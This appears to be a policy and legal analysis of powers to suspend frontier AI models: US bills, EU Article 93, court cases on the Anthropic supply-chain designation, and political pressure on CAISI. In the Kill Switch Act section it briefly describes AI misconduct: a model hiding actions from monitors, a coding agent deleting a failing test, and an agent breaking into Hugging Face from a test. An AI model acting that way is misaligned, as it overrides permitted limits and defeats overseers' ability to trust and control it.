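The European Commission has a standing power to restrict models under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security an emergency power. Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a third design in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*.

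| Design | Who may stop a model | What must exist first | Automatic end |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Secretary of Commerce | Present or impending catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Need for an appropriate measure | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has already occurred | None |
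| ARI blueprint | Senior officials, then a court | Present or imminent severe harm | 72 hours, unless the government goes to court |

Under Article 93, the Commission may request three kinds of measure where "necessary and appropriate". It may ask a provider to meet its ordinary duties under the Act. It may ask for steps to reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the Union. It may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The text requires serious concern for the second measure but not for withdrawal, the most drastic. A provider would have a good case that the EU's general principle of proportionality fills this gap.

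The word "request" understates the Commission's power, because a provider that refuses risks a heavy fine. The Commission does not have to show an emergency, set an end date or renew its finding. But its power to restrict or withdraw concerns models on the market, so it is poorly suited to a model that a company uses only internally. The Commission can also accept a provider's promises to reduce a risk and make them legally binding. The June dispute ended with similar promises from Anthropic, but no American statute provided for them.

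Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could act only after a "covered incident". One kind is unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage, which is far below the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act. Other kinds require no harm, such as a model hiding an action from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. A coding agent that deletes a failing test when asked to fix the bug is arguably pursuing such a goal. The department could probably find a covered incident for most leading models, and the main limit on its order would be that the action must be proportionate.

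The same bill would have given officials no power to act against Fable in June. Amazon's researchers had shown what a person could make the model do, but it had not escaped control or caused a disaster.

The kill switch bill might not cover the incident that its sponsors cited in support. Two days before they introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the breach began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model. The bill excludes structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties. Its supporters could reply that the agent was no longer in a test once it reached another company's computers, but the bill might still not apply because the model was unreleased. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language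 to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models to that act in response to the incident.

A developer could challenge a Homeland Security order in the federal appeals court in Washington without waiting for a second order. It would also have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if the department did not answer within five days. In the meantime, the developer would have to obey or risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

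The Kill Switch Act would protect customers better than section 8 does. A developer under an order would have to notify users as far as practicable, and the department would have to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules. A sudden shutdown could otherwise halt a business that has no alternative model ready. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) also raised this danger.

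OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June would not let officials stop a model. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release them. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response, and could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that this makes the mandatory evaluation closer to an advisory one, because disclosure does not prevent a release that the evaluator warned against and liability does not undo a catastrophe. Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim, but argues that losing the only binding power to stop a model would reduce safety.

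ARI would let the government issue an order immediately but require it to go to court within 72 hours to keep the order in force. The order would then continue during an expedited case, but it would lapse if the court had not ruled within a fixed period. The court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under the 72-hour deadline, Lutnick would have had until 5:21 p.m. on Monday 15 June to take his evidence to a judge. ARI does not specify the length of the fixed period or define severe harm, so Congress would have to do both.

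Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts, the bill would let the Commerce Department stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The harm thresholds resemble those of section 8, but the risk must be "near-term", and no other federal agency could suspend the model. This power seems narrower than the one in the framework Anthropic published two days before the June order. By Khan's account, the framework proposed testing like that of the Federal Aviation Administration and would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail.

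### Emergency orders or licences

An emergency order can shut down a model that runs on the developer's servers, but it comes too late to recall weights that the developer has published or an exploit that an attacker has already built.

This objection applies most strongly to the AI Kill Switch Act, which makes officials wait for an incident. Section 8 would let the Secretary act before release, because the power covers development and an "impending" risk is enough. Finding out in time would be harder, because developers would have to publish a report on a new model only when they deploy it, and officials might not learn of a dangerous ability until then. Quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use would help, as would the duty of the largest developers' assessors to warn officials of an imminent risk within 72 hours. However, the Secretary would not have to act on a warning.

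Licensing would solve the timing problem by requiring permission before every release. Under section 8, a model stays available unless the Secretary makes a finding, but under a licensing law it would stay off the market until the agency approved it. This would make the release of dangerous models less likely, but it would also delay harmless ones.

Invented figures can illustrate the cost of licensing. Suppose developers release 50 covered models a year, a licence delays each by 30 days, and each day of delay costs the public $5 million. Licensing would then cost $7.5 billion a year. To justify this cost, it would have to prevent about three $10 billion catastrophes every four years that emergency orders would not. If only five releases a year needed a licence, the cost would fall to $750 million, and licensing would be justified if it prevented one such catastrophe every 13 years. A catastrophe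 that killed thousands of people would cost far more, which would strengthen the case for licensing.

Opponents of licensing also fear what an official could demand in return for permission, but officials could make such demands even without a licensing power. ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. Section 8 could have a similar effect, because a Secretary could threaten to issue an order unless a company delayed its launch. The threat would be credible, since the company could lose 45 days of sales without a court hearing. Developers might then start asking for approval that no law requires.

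ARI proposes settling more of these decisions in advance. Each developer would have to write into its safety plan the conditions under which it would stop developing or deploying a model, subject to federal minimum standards. Officials could then enforce a known condition, such as a particular test result, without having to establish an emergency. The plan would still miss dangers that nobody had thought to test for, so ARI's proposal also keeps the emergency power.

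One part of ARI's plan comes close to licensing. If officials and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, further development or deployment would halt until they resolved the dispute. An agency could block a model by prolonging the disagreement, unless the statute set a deadline for resolving it.

As with missed testing deadlines, the case for withholding a model until officials approve its release is strongest when the developer plans to publish its weights. For models that stay on the developer's servers, earlier warning and a fast emergency order would give much of the same protection with less delay.

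## What courts require of the statute and the agency

Courts can strike down a statute that leaves too much for an AI agency to decide, and they can set aside what the agency does under a valid statute. American judges have almost never struck down a federal law for delegating too much, but they regularly set aside agency decisions.

### How much Congress may leave to an agency

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which may not pass that power on to officials. Since 1928, however, the Supreme Court has let Congress leave even large decisions to an agency if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Court has found that principle missing in only two cases, both from 1935.

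The test is easy to pass, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect "sufficient" money from telecommunications companies to subsidise services for rural areas, schools and people on low incomes, but had set no maximum. The Court upheld the scheme six to three. It held that Congress must make clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority, and that "sufficient" set a limit because the commission could not collect more than the subsidies needed.

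An AI safety standard would probably pass too. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Court upheld the power to set air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health", and held that Congress need not specify how much of a harm is too much. The FRONTIER Act's "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" is no vaguer, since the bill names the factors that officials must weigh. But the Court expects more guidance when an agency's power reaches across the economy, and the three dissenters in 2025 wanted a stricter test. A statute that names the harms and the factors to weigh is therefore more likely to be upheld than one that only tells officials to keep AI safe.

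In *Consumers' Research*, the Court also accepted a private company's role in running the subsidy fund because the commission kept the final say. An AI statute would be much easier to challenge in court if it let a private verification organisation bind a developer and gave no official the power to overrule that organisation.

### Emergency powers and major questions

Officials who rely on an old statute for a new purpose also face the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear authorisation from Congress before officials exercise a power of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan for moving electricity generation away from coal.

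In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that a 1977 law letting the President "regulate … importation" in an emergency did not authorise tariffs. President Trump had imposed tariffs under that law, and the government collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

The six justices who struck down the tariffs disagreed about the major questions doctrine (Arnold & Porter, *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open*, 2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that there is "no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes", and that the doctrine can also apply in foreign affairs. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion (Reason, 2026). The other three relied on the text of the law (SCOTUSblog,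 *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*, 2026).

Roberts's remarks about emergencies therefore lack a majority, and The Regulatory Review describes the doctrine as more tenuous after the case. For an AI agency, the result probably matters more than the doctrine. Six justices refused to read a few general words as granting a huge power, even though the President had declared an emergency.

A developer could use the same argument against an order like Lutnick's, which relied on a power over "specific exports" to make a model unavailable to Americans. The government would answer that switching off two models for 18 days is trivial compared with a worldwide tariff programme. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would avoid most of this dispute, because it expressly allows the Secretary to suspend a model.

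### Legal questions and technical judgements

For 40 years, federal courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges may still learn from an agency's interpretation, but they must decide for themselves what the law means.

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending". Before 2024, a court might have accepted a Secretary's reading of those words to cover harm expected in three years simply because it was plausible, but a court would now choose the better reading.

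Congress can still leave a choice to officials if it does so in the statute. The Court's examples were a law that lets an agency define a term and one that uses flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge would then check that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. The bill clearly leaves such a choice to the Under Secretary, who may order ad hoc assessments as that official "determines necessary".

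Judges check an agency's reasoning under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which bars "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court listed four faults that make a decision arbitrary:

- relying on factors that Congress did not intend the agency to consider;
- ignoring an important aspect of the problem;
- giving an explanation that contradicts the evidence;
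- reaching a conclusion too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of view.

Courts normally judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot invent better ones later. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about storing nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. If an official explained why a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping to cause a catastrophe, the decision would probably survive review even if the judge suspected that 1 in 5,000 was closer. It probably would not survive if the official had ignored the agency's own test results.

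### The President's power to dismiss regulators

Congress used to have another way to limit political influence: protecting an agency's leaders from dismissal. The president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

The Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* concluded that the ruling probably applies to other commissions that can sue in federal court, issue binding regulations or decide claims. In a companion case, the Court did not let Trump remove a Federal Reserve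 governor, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. An AI regulator would struggle to claim the same exception, because in 2025 the Court had tied the Federal Reserve's special position to the history of the early national banks.

Congress could still create an AI commission with fixed terms and members from both parties. But if the commission could make rules or stop models, a President who disliked a decision could dismiss the members who made it. Congress might be better able to protect the head of an office from dismissal if the office only tests models and publishes results.

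The precise wording of an AI statute matters more than it did before *Slaughter*. When officials can be fired at any time, a vague standard in effect gives the President the discretion that Congress meant for experts.

### Anthropic v. Department of War

Two courts have reviewed in detail a federal decision against an AI developer, in a dispute about military purchasing. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation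 in a different court.

Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August and found the government's evidence thin (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote it on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation.

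Lin had a good deal to check even in this short memo. The statute in her case, section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national-security system. Michael had relied on contract terms that Anthropic had stated openly, and Lin held that stating terms openly was not the covert conduct the law describes.

Michael had also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests each new version before installing it. Government lawyers dropped the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin treated this change as a sign that the government's original reason was not its real one.

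Hegseth also had to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to tell Congress which measures he had considered. He made the required statement, but Lin found no evidence that anyone had considered an alternative. His department's rules required its under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead.

The memo's complaint about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" was also evidence of motive. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told the company they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech, and held that it had denied the company due process by giving it no chance to respond first.

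Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order exceeded the President's constitutional powers but won almost everything else. Lin set aside the designation and permanently barred the agencies from enforcing the directives, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. If Hegseth had given no reasons, Lin would have had less evidence of his motive, but his silence, unlike Lutnick's in his June letter, could have been a ground for setting the designation aside under the APA.

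### A different result in Washington

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, who also wrote the *Changji Esquel* opinion on export controls, wrote for the majority. The two courts differed on more than the wording of the statutes:

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
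| Source of the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Final catch-all | Otherwise subvert a system | Otherwise manipulate a product |
| Procedural failures | Could have affected the decision | Harmless |
| Retaliation claim | Succeeded | Failed |
| Designation | Set aside | Upheld |

Katsas read "manipulate" to include training a model to refuse certain tasks, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The statute did not require bad intent because it depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the ruling as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that an honest contractor's open restrictions were not the kind of risk Congress had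 in mind, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Henderson's reading seems more natural, since "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage. But it would be safer for Congress to leave out such catch-all phrases. An AI statute that allowed orders against models that "otherwise endanger" the public could give the agency almost unlimited power, even if the other dangers it listed were precisely defined.

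Anthropic says in its petition for rehearing that the D.C. Circuit majority excused the lack of a prior hearing because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Under that reasoning, procedural requirements would matter less when an official is more determined. Congress could prevent this by providing that an order has no effect if the official skips a required step.

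Neither case is necessarily over. Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full Washington court on 13 October, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In California, the government's appeal against Lin's earlier preliminary injunction was still open in October. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action on Lin's final judgment at that point. The Washington designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contractors' defence work.

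### Delegation in the European Union

The European Court of Justice set a stricter rule on delegation in *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). An Italian steelmaker had objected to charges under a scrap-metal scheme that the Coal and Steel Community's executive had left private bodies in Brussels to run. The court ruled that the executive could delegate clearly defined powers that courts could check against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion to make economic policy.

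The Court relaxed this rule in 2014, when Britain challenged the emergency power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to ban short selling, which means betting that a share price will fall. Britain argued that this gave an agency too much discretion. The Court upheld the power because the legislation limited it closely. ESMA could act only against a threat to markets or financial stability with cross-border effects, and only if national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult other bodies first, and a ban lapsed after three months unless ESMA renewed it.

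These cases hardly limit the AI Office, because it is part of the Commission and not a separate agency. If the EU gave an independent agency the Commission's power to restrict AI models, the words "necessary and appropriate" would probably be too loose, and legislators would have to add conditions like those on ESMA's powers. Keeping the Office inside the Commission avoids that problem, but it leaves decisions about dangerous models with a political body that wants Europe's AI industry to grow.

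The Commission must still defend its decisions in court. *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) is a useful precedent because it also concerned an uncertain danger. The EU had banned an antibiotic in animal feed for fear that it would create resistant bacteria, although its scientific committee had found no immediate risk. The EU's lower court upheld the ban. It held that officials may act before the science is certain, but not on a purely hypothetical risk, and that if they reject expert advice, their reasons must be of comparable scientific quality. An American statute could similarly require the Secretary of Commerce to answer CAISI's findings in writing before overriding them.

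### Purpose and reasonableness in Britain

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for delegating too much power. They control ministers mainly by asking whether they have used their powers for the purposes Parliament intended. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), dairy farmers near London complained that the national marketing scheme underpaid them. The minister could refer the complaint to a committee but refused, partly because he might have had to act on its report. The House of Lords held that he had to use his discretion to promote the purposes of the Act, and ordered him to reconsider.

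A British AI minister with a broad power to suspend dangerous models could therefore not use it to punish a company's politics or protect a domestic rival. Such a motive would be hard to prove, since ministers have no general duty to give reasons. The judges in *Padfield* said a court may infer that a minister had no good reason if all the known facts point against the decision, but a minister could often defeat that inference with a vague claim about national security.

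Unreasonableness is a weaker check. Under the *Wednesbury* test, from a 1947 case, a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have made the decision. Competent evaluators can disagree widely about a frontier model, so few suspensions would fail that test. A British statute would protect developers better if it stated its purpose narrowly and required the agency to give written reasons.

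### Whether judges can assess an urgent technical risk

Judicial review helped Anthropic in California, but it took time. Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction 17 days after the company sued, then delayed its effect for seven days so that the government could appeal. On the same schedule, a suit filed on the day of the June export order would have produced a ruling on 29 June that took effect on 6 July, six days after Lutnick lifted the controls.

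Supporters of the Pentagon argue that judges should interfere less. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, accepts that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking national security. But he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vital supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. In April, the Washington court refused to suspend the designation before it for similar reasons. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed one company's financial losses against judges managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict.

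*Judge* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the government's lawyers also told Lin that AI models are too enormous and opaque for the department to evaluate like hardware. This argument weakens the case for deference as much as it helps it. Courts defer to agencies because agencies know more, and an agency that says it cannot evaluate a model has given up part of its claim to know more.

Lin had to read a definition, compare a memo with undisputed evidence and check whether officials had followed their own procedure, but she did not have to estimate the chance of sabotage. Judges routinely review definitions, evidence and procedure, and such a review would also have exposed most of the weaknesses in the June order. They are much less qualified to decide whether a new jailbreak gives attackers a serious advantage.

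Judges' lack of technical expertise is a reason to limit what they decide in the first days, while still letting them review the order. Within a week, a court could rule on whether the official had the power to issue the order, made the required finding and had some evidence for it. A later hearing with independent experts could address the size of the danger. Officials could still act first in a real emergency, as due process already allows, but in *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense* (August 2026) the Washington court required a specific reason for the urgency, not just a reference to national security.

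A developer can sue over an order it considers too strict, but under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) American courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. People endangered by a model that the agency did not act against would therefore usually have no case, unless Congress had given the agency a specific duty to act. Congress could, for instance, require a written decision within ten days of an assessor's warning and let a state attorney general sue if the agency did not issue one.

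## Agency incentives and the case for fixed rules

Courts check whether an agency has stayed within its statute but mostly leave its judgement alone, so a good deal depends on what its officials want. People who favour fixed rules doubt that officials will want what the public wants. Their argument has four premises:

1. An AI safety agency's aims will differ from the public's.
2. A legislature can predict whether the agency will be too strict or too lenient.
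3. An agency that is free to decide later cannot make a believable promise now.
4. Rules bind the officials who apply them.

### Blame, industry and political direction

Agency bias is the gap between the strictness an agency prefers and the strictness the legislature would choose given the same facts. Fear of blame can make an agency too cautious. Industry influence or a duty to promote economic growth can make it too lenient, and politicians can push it in either direction.

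An official who clears a model that later helps someone kill a hundred people can expect a congressional hearing, but can expect much less trouble for delaying a harmless model by three months, because the people who would have used it don't know what they missed. Suppose a model offers benefits worth $50 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a $10 billion loss. The expected loss is $10 million, so the public gains from the model's release. But an official who counts just a tenth of the benefits, because nobody will complain about losing the rest, weighs $5 million in benefits against a $10 million expected loss and blocks the model.

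The political scientist Daniel Carpenter described a similar incentive at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Reputation and Power* (2010). The agency owes much of its authority to its reputation for protecting patients. That reputation grew greatly in 1962, when Americans learned that an FDA reviewer had held back thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Approving one dangerous drug could do lasting damage to that reputation.

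Delay is sometimes visible, however. In a 2002 article, Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease had wealthier patient groups and more press coverage. AI companies and their business customers are at least as well organised. When Fable 5 went offline in June, a customer sued within two weeks and four members of Congress demanded an explanation. But they were objecting to the loss of a model they had already used. Over-caution is more likely before release, when a model has no customers yet.

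Fear of criticism can also make officials lenient. The economist Clare Leaver modelled this in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009), where officials want to serve the public but also to hide their mistakes. A company that is treated too strictly complains and exposes the error, while one that is treated too generously says nothing. Leaver tested the idea on the state commissions that regulate American electricity prices. Longer terms of office, which presumably gave commissioners less reason to fear criticism, were associated with more price reviews and lower household bills.

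Electricity customers rarely notice when a regulator has been too generous to utilities, whereas an AI catastrophe would be obvious to everyone. An AI agency might therefore be lenient while only developers are watching it, and become strict after a disaster or a prominent warning.

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of industry influence, argued that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies each have billions at stake, while each member of the public has too little at stake to lobby. Economists call the result capture. Stigler stressed that established companies also want the state to keep competitors out, so capture can produce strict rules as well as lenient ones. A captured AI agency might therefore set expensive requirements that Google could easily meet and a new company could not.

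David Sacks has accused Anthropic of pursuing this kind of capture by stoking fear of AI, according to Fortune (2026). The accusation does not fit well with the company's proposal for a lower compute threshold, which Anthropic expects to affect itself more than most rivals.

An agency can also favour industry without any lobbying if its department has a duty to promote growth. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. The department also told CAISI to help guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A conscientious official could conclude that publishing an American model's weaknesses would make that task harder. Transformer reported that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense Department because of this conflict. A move would reduce the pressure to promote growth,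 but the Defense Department buys AI models and has its own reasons to want them.

Political direction is harder to call a bias, because voters elect presidents and ministers to direct agencies. An agency that ignored a newly elected government would not obviously serve the public better. But a statute can let political leaders set general policy in public while forbidding them to intervene in one company's case or hold back a test result.

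### Political pressure on CAISI in 2026

CAISI's recent history supports the worry about political direction more clearly than the other two. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre. According to Transformer, the White House removed him four days into the job, which people attributed partly to the White House's hostility towards Anthropic. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) also reports that officials hired and fired a director within days.

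*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder version, in which Burns was still onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. An official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. The accounts disagree about whether Burns had really started and who made the decision, but they agree that officials reversed the appointment. Officials could have had a good reason to hesitate over someone who had just left a company the centre tests, since that might reduce industry influence, but they did not give that reason.

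Fall left in July after three months (Axios, *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited press reports that the White House had ousted Fall too. But *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department called the departure a resignation and that an official said the appointment had always been interim. Fall's departure is therefore poor evidence of political pressure, although it left the centre without a permanent head.

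The administration also restricted what the centre could publish. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report from June, said officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the executive order of 2 June. The pause came amid concern that criminals or terrorists could misuse models such as Mythos. Transformer also reported the halt. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). His letter shows that concern about the halt crossed party lines, but it relies on press reports and so does not independently confirm the halt.

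Some work continued. On 17 July NIST (2026) released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The data company Scale AI later published a chemistry test developed with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

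Both July assessments were about foreign competitors of American companies. This is consistent with a bias towards the domestic industry, but also with the security explanation, because a detailed report on an American model could help attackers find its weaknesses. The Kimi K3 report included average scores for the leading American models, so officials evidently thought some such figures were safe enough to publish. They could have continued to publish summary scores while keeping the details secret.

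In May the Commerce Department had also removed details of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website. Both Transformer and The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported that the department gave no explanation. Some officials feared that early access to models would attract foreign spies. Without a stated reason, the deletion is weak evidence for or against any of the three biases.

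In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the science adviser Michael Kratsios, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information citing a White House official. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report to a White House office informally. Some people the AP interviewed feared that CAISI might soften its findings to please the technology industry, while others thought the move might bring it more attention and money. The hopeful view is reasonable, given how little influence CAISI had in June. But the arrangement depended on particular people, and by late November Trump had replaced Cairncross, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*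 reported.

Accounts of the June order against Anthropic also suggest that it was politically directed. Transformer described the order as the outcome of a struggle for influence among Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) also describes Bessent and Wiles as influential but gives Lutnick a larger role. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official says the Commerce Department made the decision. None of these accounts gives CAISI's technical staff a decisive role.

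Personal feelings may have mattered too. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes an administration official complaining that Anthropic "screwed us" and another source suggesting that an "attitude fix" might resolve the dispute. The remarks were anonymous, and officials also gave technical reasons, but a company's attitude doesn't show whether its safeguards work.

The evidence of blame avoidance is weaker. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing a source close to Anthropic, that the company had told the government about Fable's release several times in advance and officials had not objected. Officials acted the day after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent about the jailbreak. If they had done nothing after that warning and an attack had followed, they would have had little defence. But they may simply have been responding to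 new information, and they had already threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier over a foreign company's access to Mythos.

Jassy's call also shows that one company can prompt a restriction on another, but it is a poor example of capture because Amazon has invested in Anthropic.

### Predicting which way the agency will lean

A legislature that knows the likely bias can choose a limit to match it:

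| Expected bias | Limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too strict | A ceiling on what the agency may demand | A developer may release its model if officials miss a 30-day testing deadline |
| Too lenient | A floor on what the agency must demand | Officials must restrict a model that fails a published test |
| Political direction | Insulation of individual decisions | The testing office must publish its results by a fixed date |

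The wrong choice can make matters worse. For example, the FRONTIER Act's one-way rule on the compute threshold would restrain a strict Under Secretary but might help a lenient one exempt more developers.

Events in June 2026 suggest that Congress would struggle to predict an agency's bias. On 2 June the White House disclaimed mandatory licensing, and ten days later the administration imposed a worldwide licence requirement on two models. An agency created under one president may also serve under another with opposite views.

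Congress could predict different agency behavior in different situations. It could expect an agency to be lenient in routine reviews that only developers pay attention to, and overcautious after a public warning. It might therefore require action when a model fails a routine test, and put a short time limit on emergency orders. It could also set both a minimum and a maximum response, but if the two were close together, officials could make little use of what they learned from testing.

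Another approach is to write procedures that reveal the agency's leanings early. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) that legislators use procedure for this purpose. If an agency must announce a proposal and take comments, affected groups can alert legislators before the decision is final. Legislators can also favour particular groups by deciding who gets information and a chance to be heard. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach by letting state attorneys general receive assessors' reports.

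But such procedures serve the politicians who write them, whose aims may also differ from the public's. They work best for groups that know they have something at stake. A developer will read every notice about its own model, but the people whom the model might later injure do not know they are at risk. The procedures also do not constrain an agency that can skip notice, as the Commerce Department could in June.

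An advantage of insulation is that legislators don't have to predict the direction of political pressure. In one paper, the Tony Blair Institute wanted Britain's AI institute to have "operational freedom and limited political control". It pointed to Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was supposed to become independent but never did, and became less effective as a result. In the same paper, it wanted thresholds and test standards left largely to expert bodies, not fixed by statute. Someone who fears political interference can therefore favour discretion, as long as the right people exercise it.

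Transformer argued that putting CAISI into statute would help protect it from political influence. The AI Security and Innovation Act would make the centre harder to close, but it would also let the director choose whether to publish an evaluation. A president could still halt publication, as the administration did in June, by pressuring the director. Congress could prevent this by requiring publication within, say, 60 days, unless the director sent Congress written reasons for keeping a particular result secret.

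### Why an agency may not keep its promises

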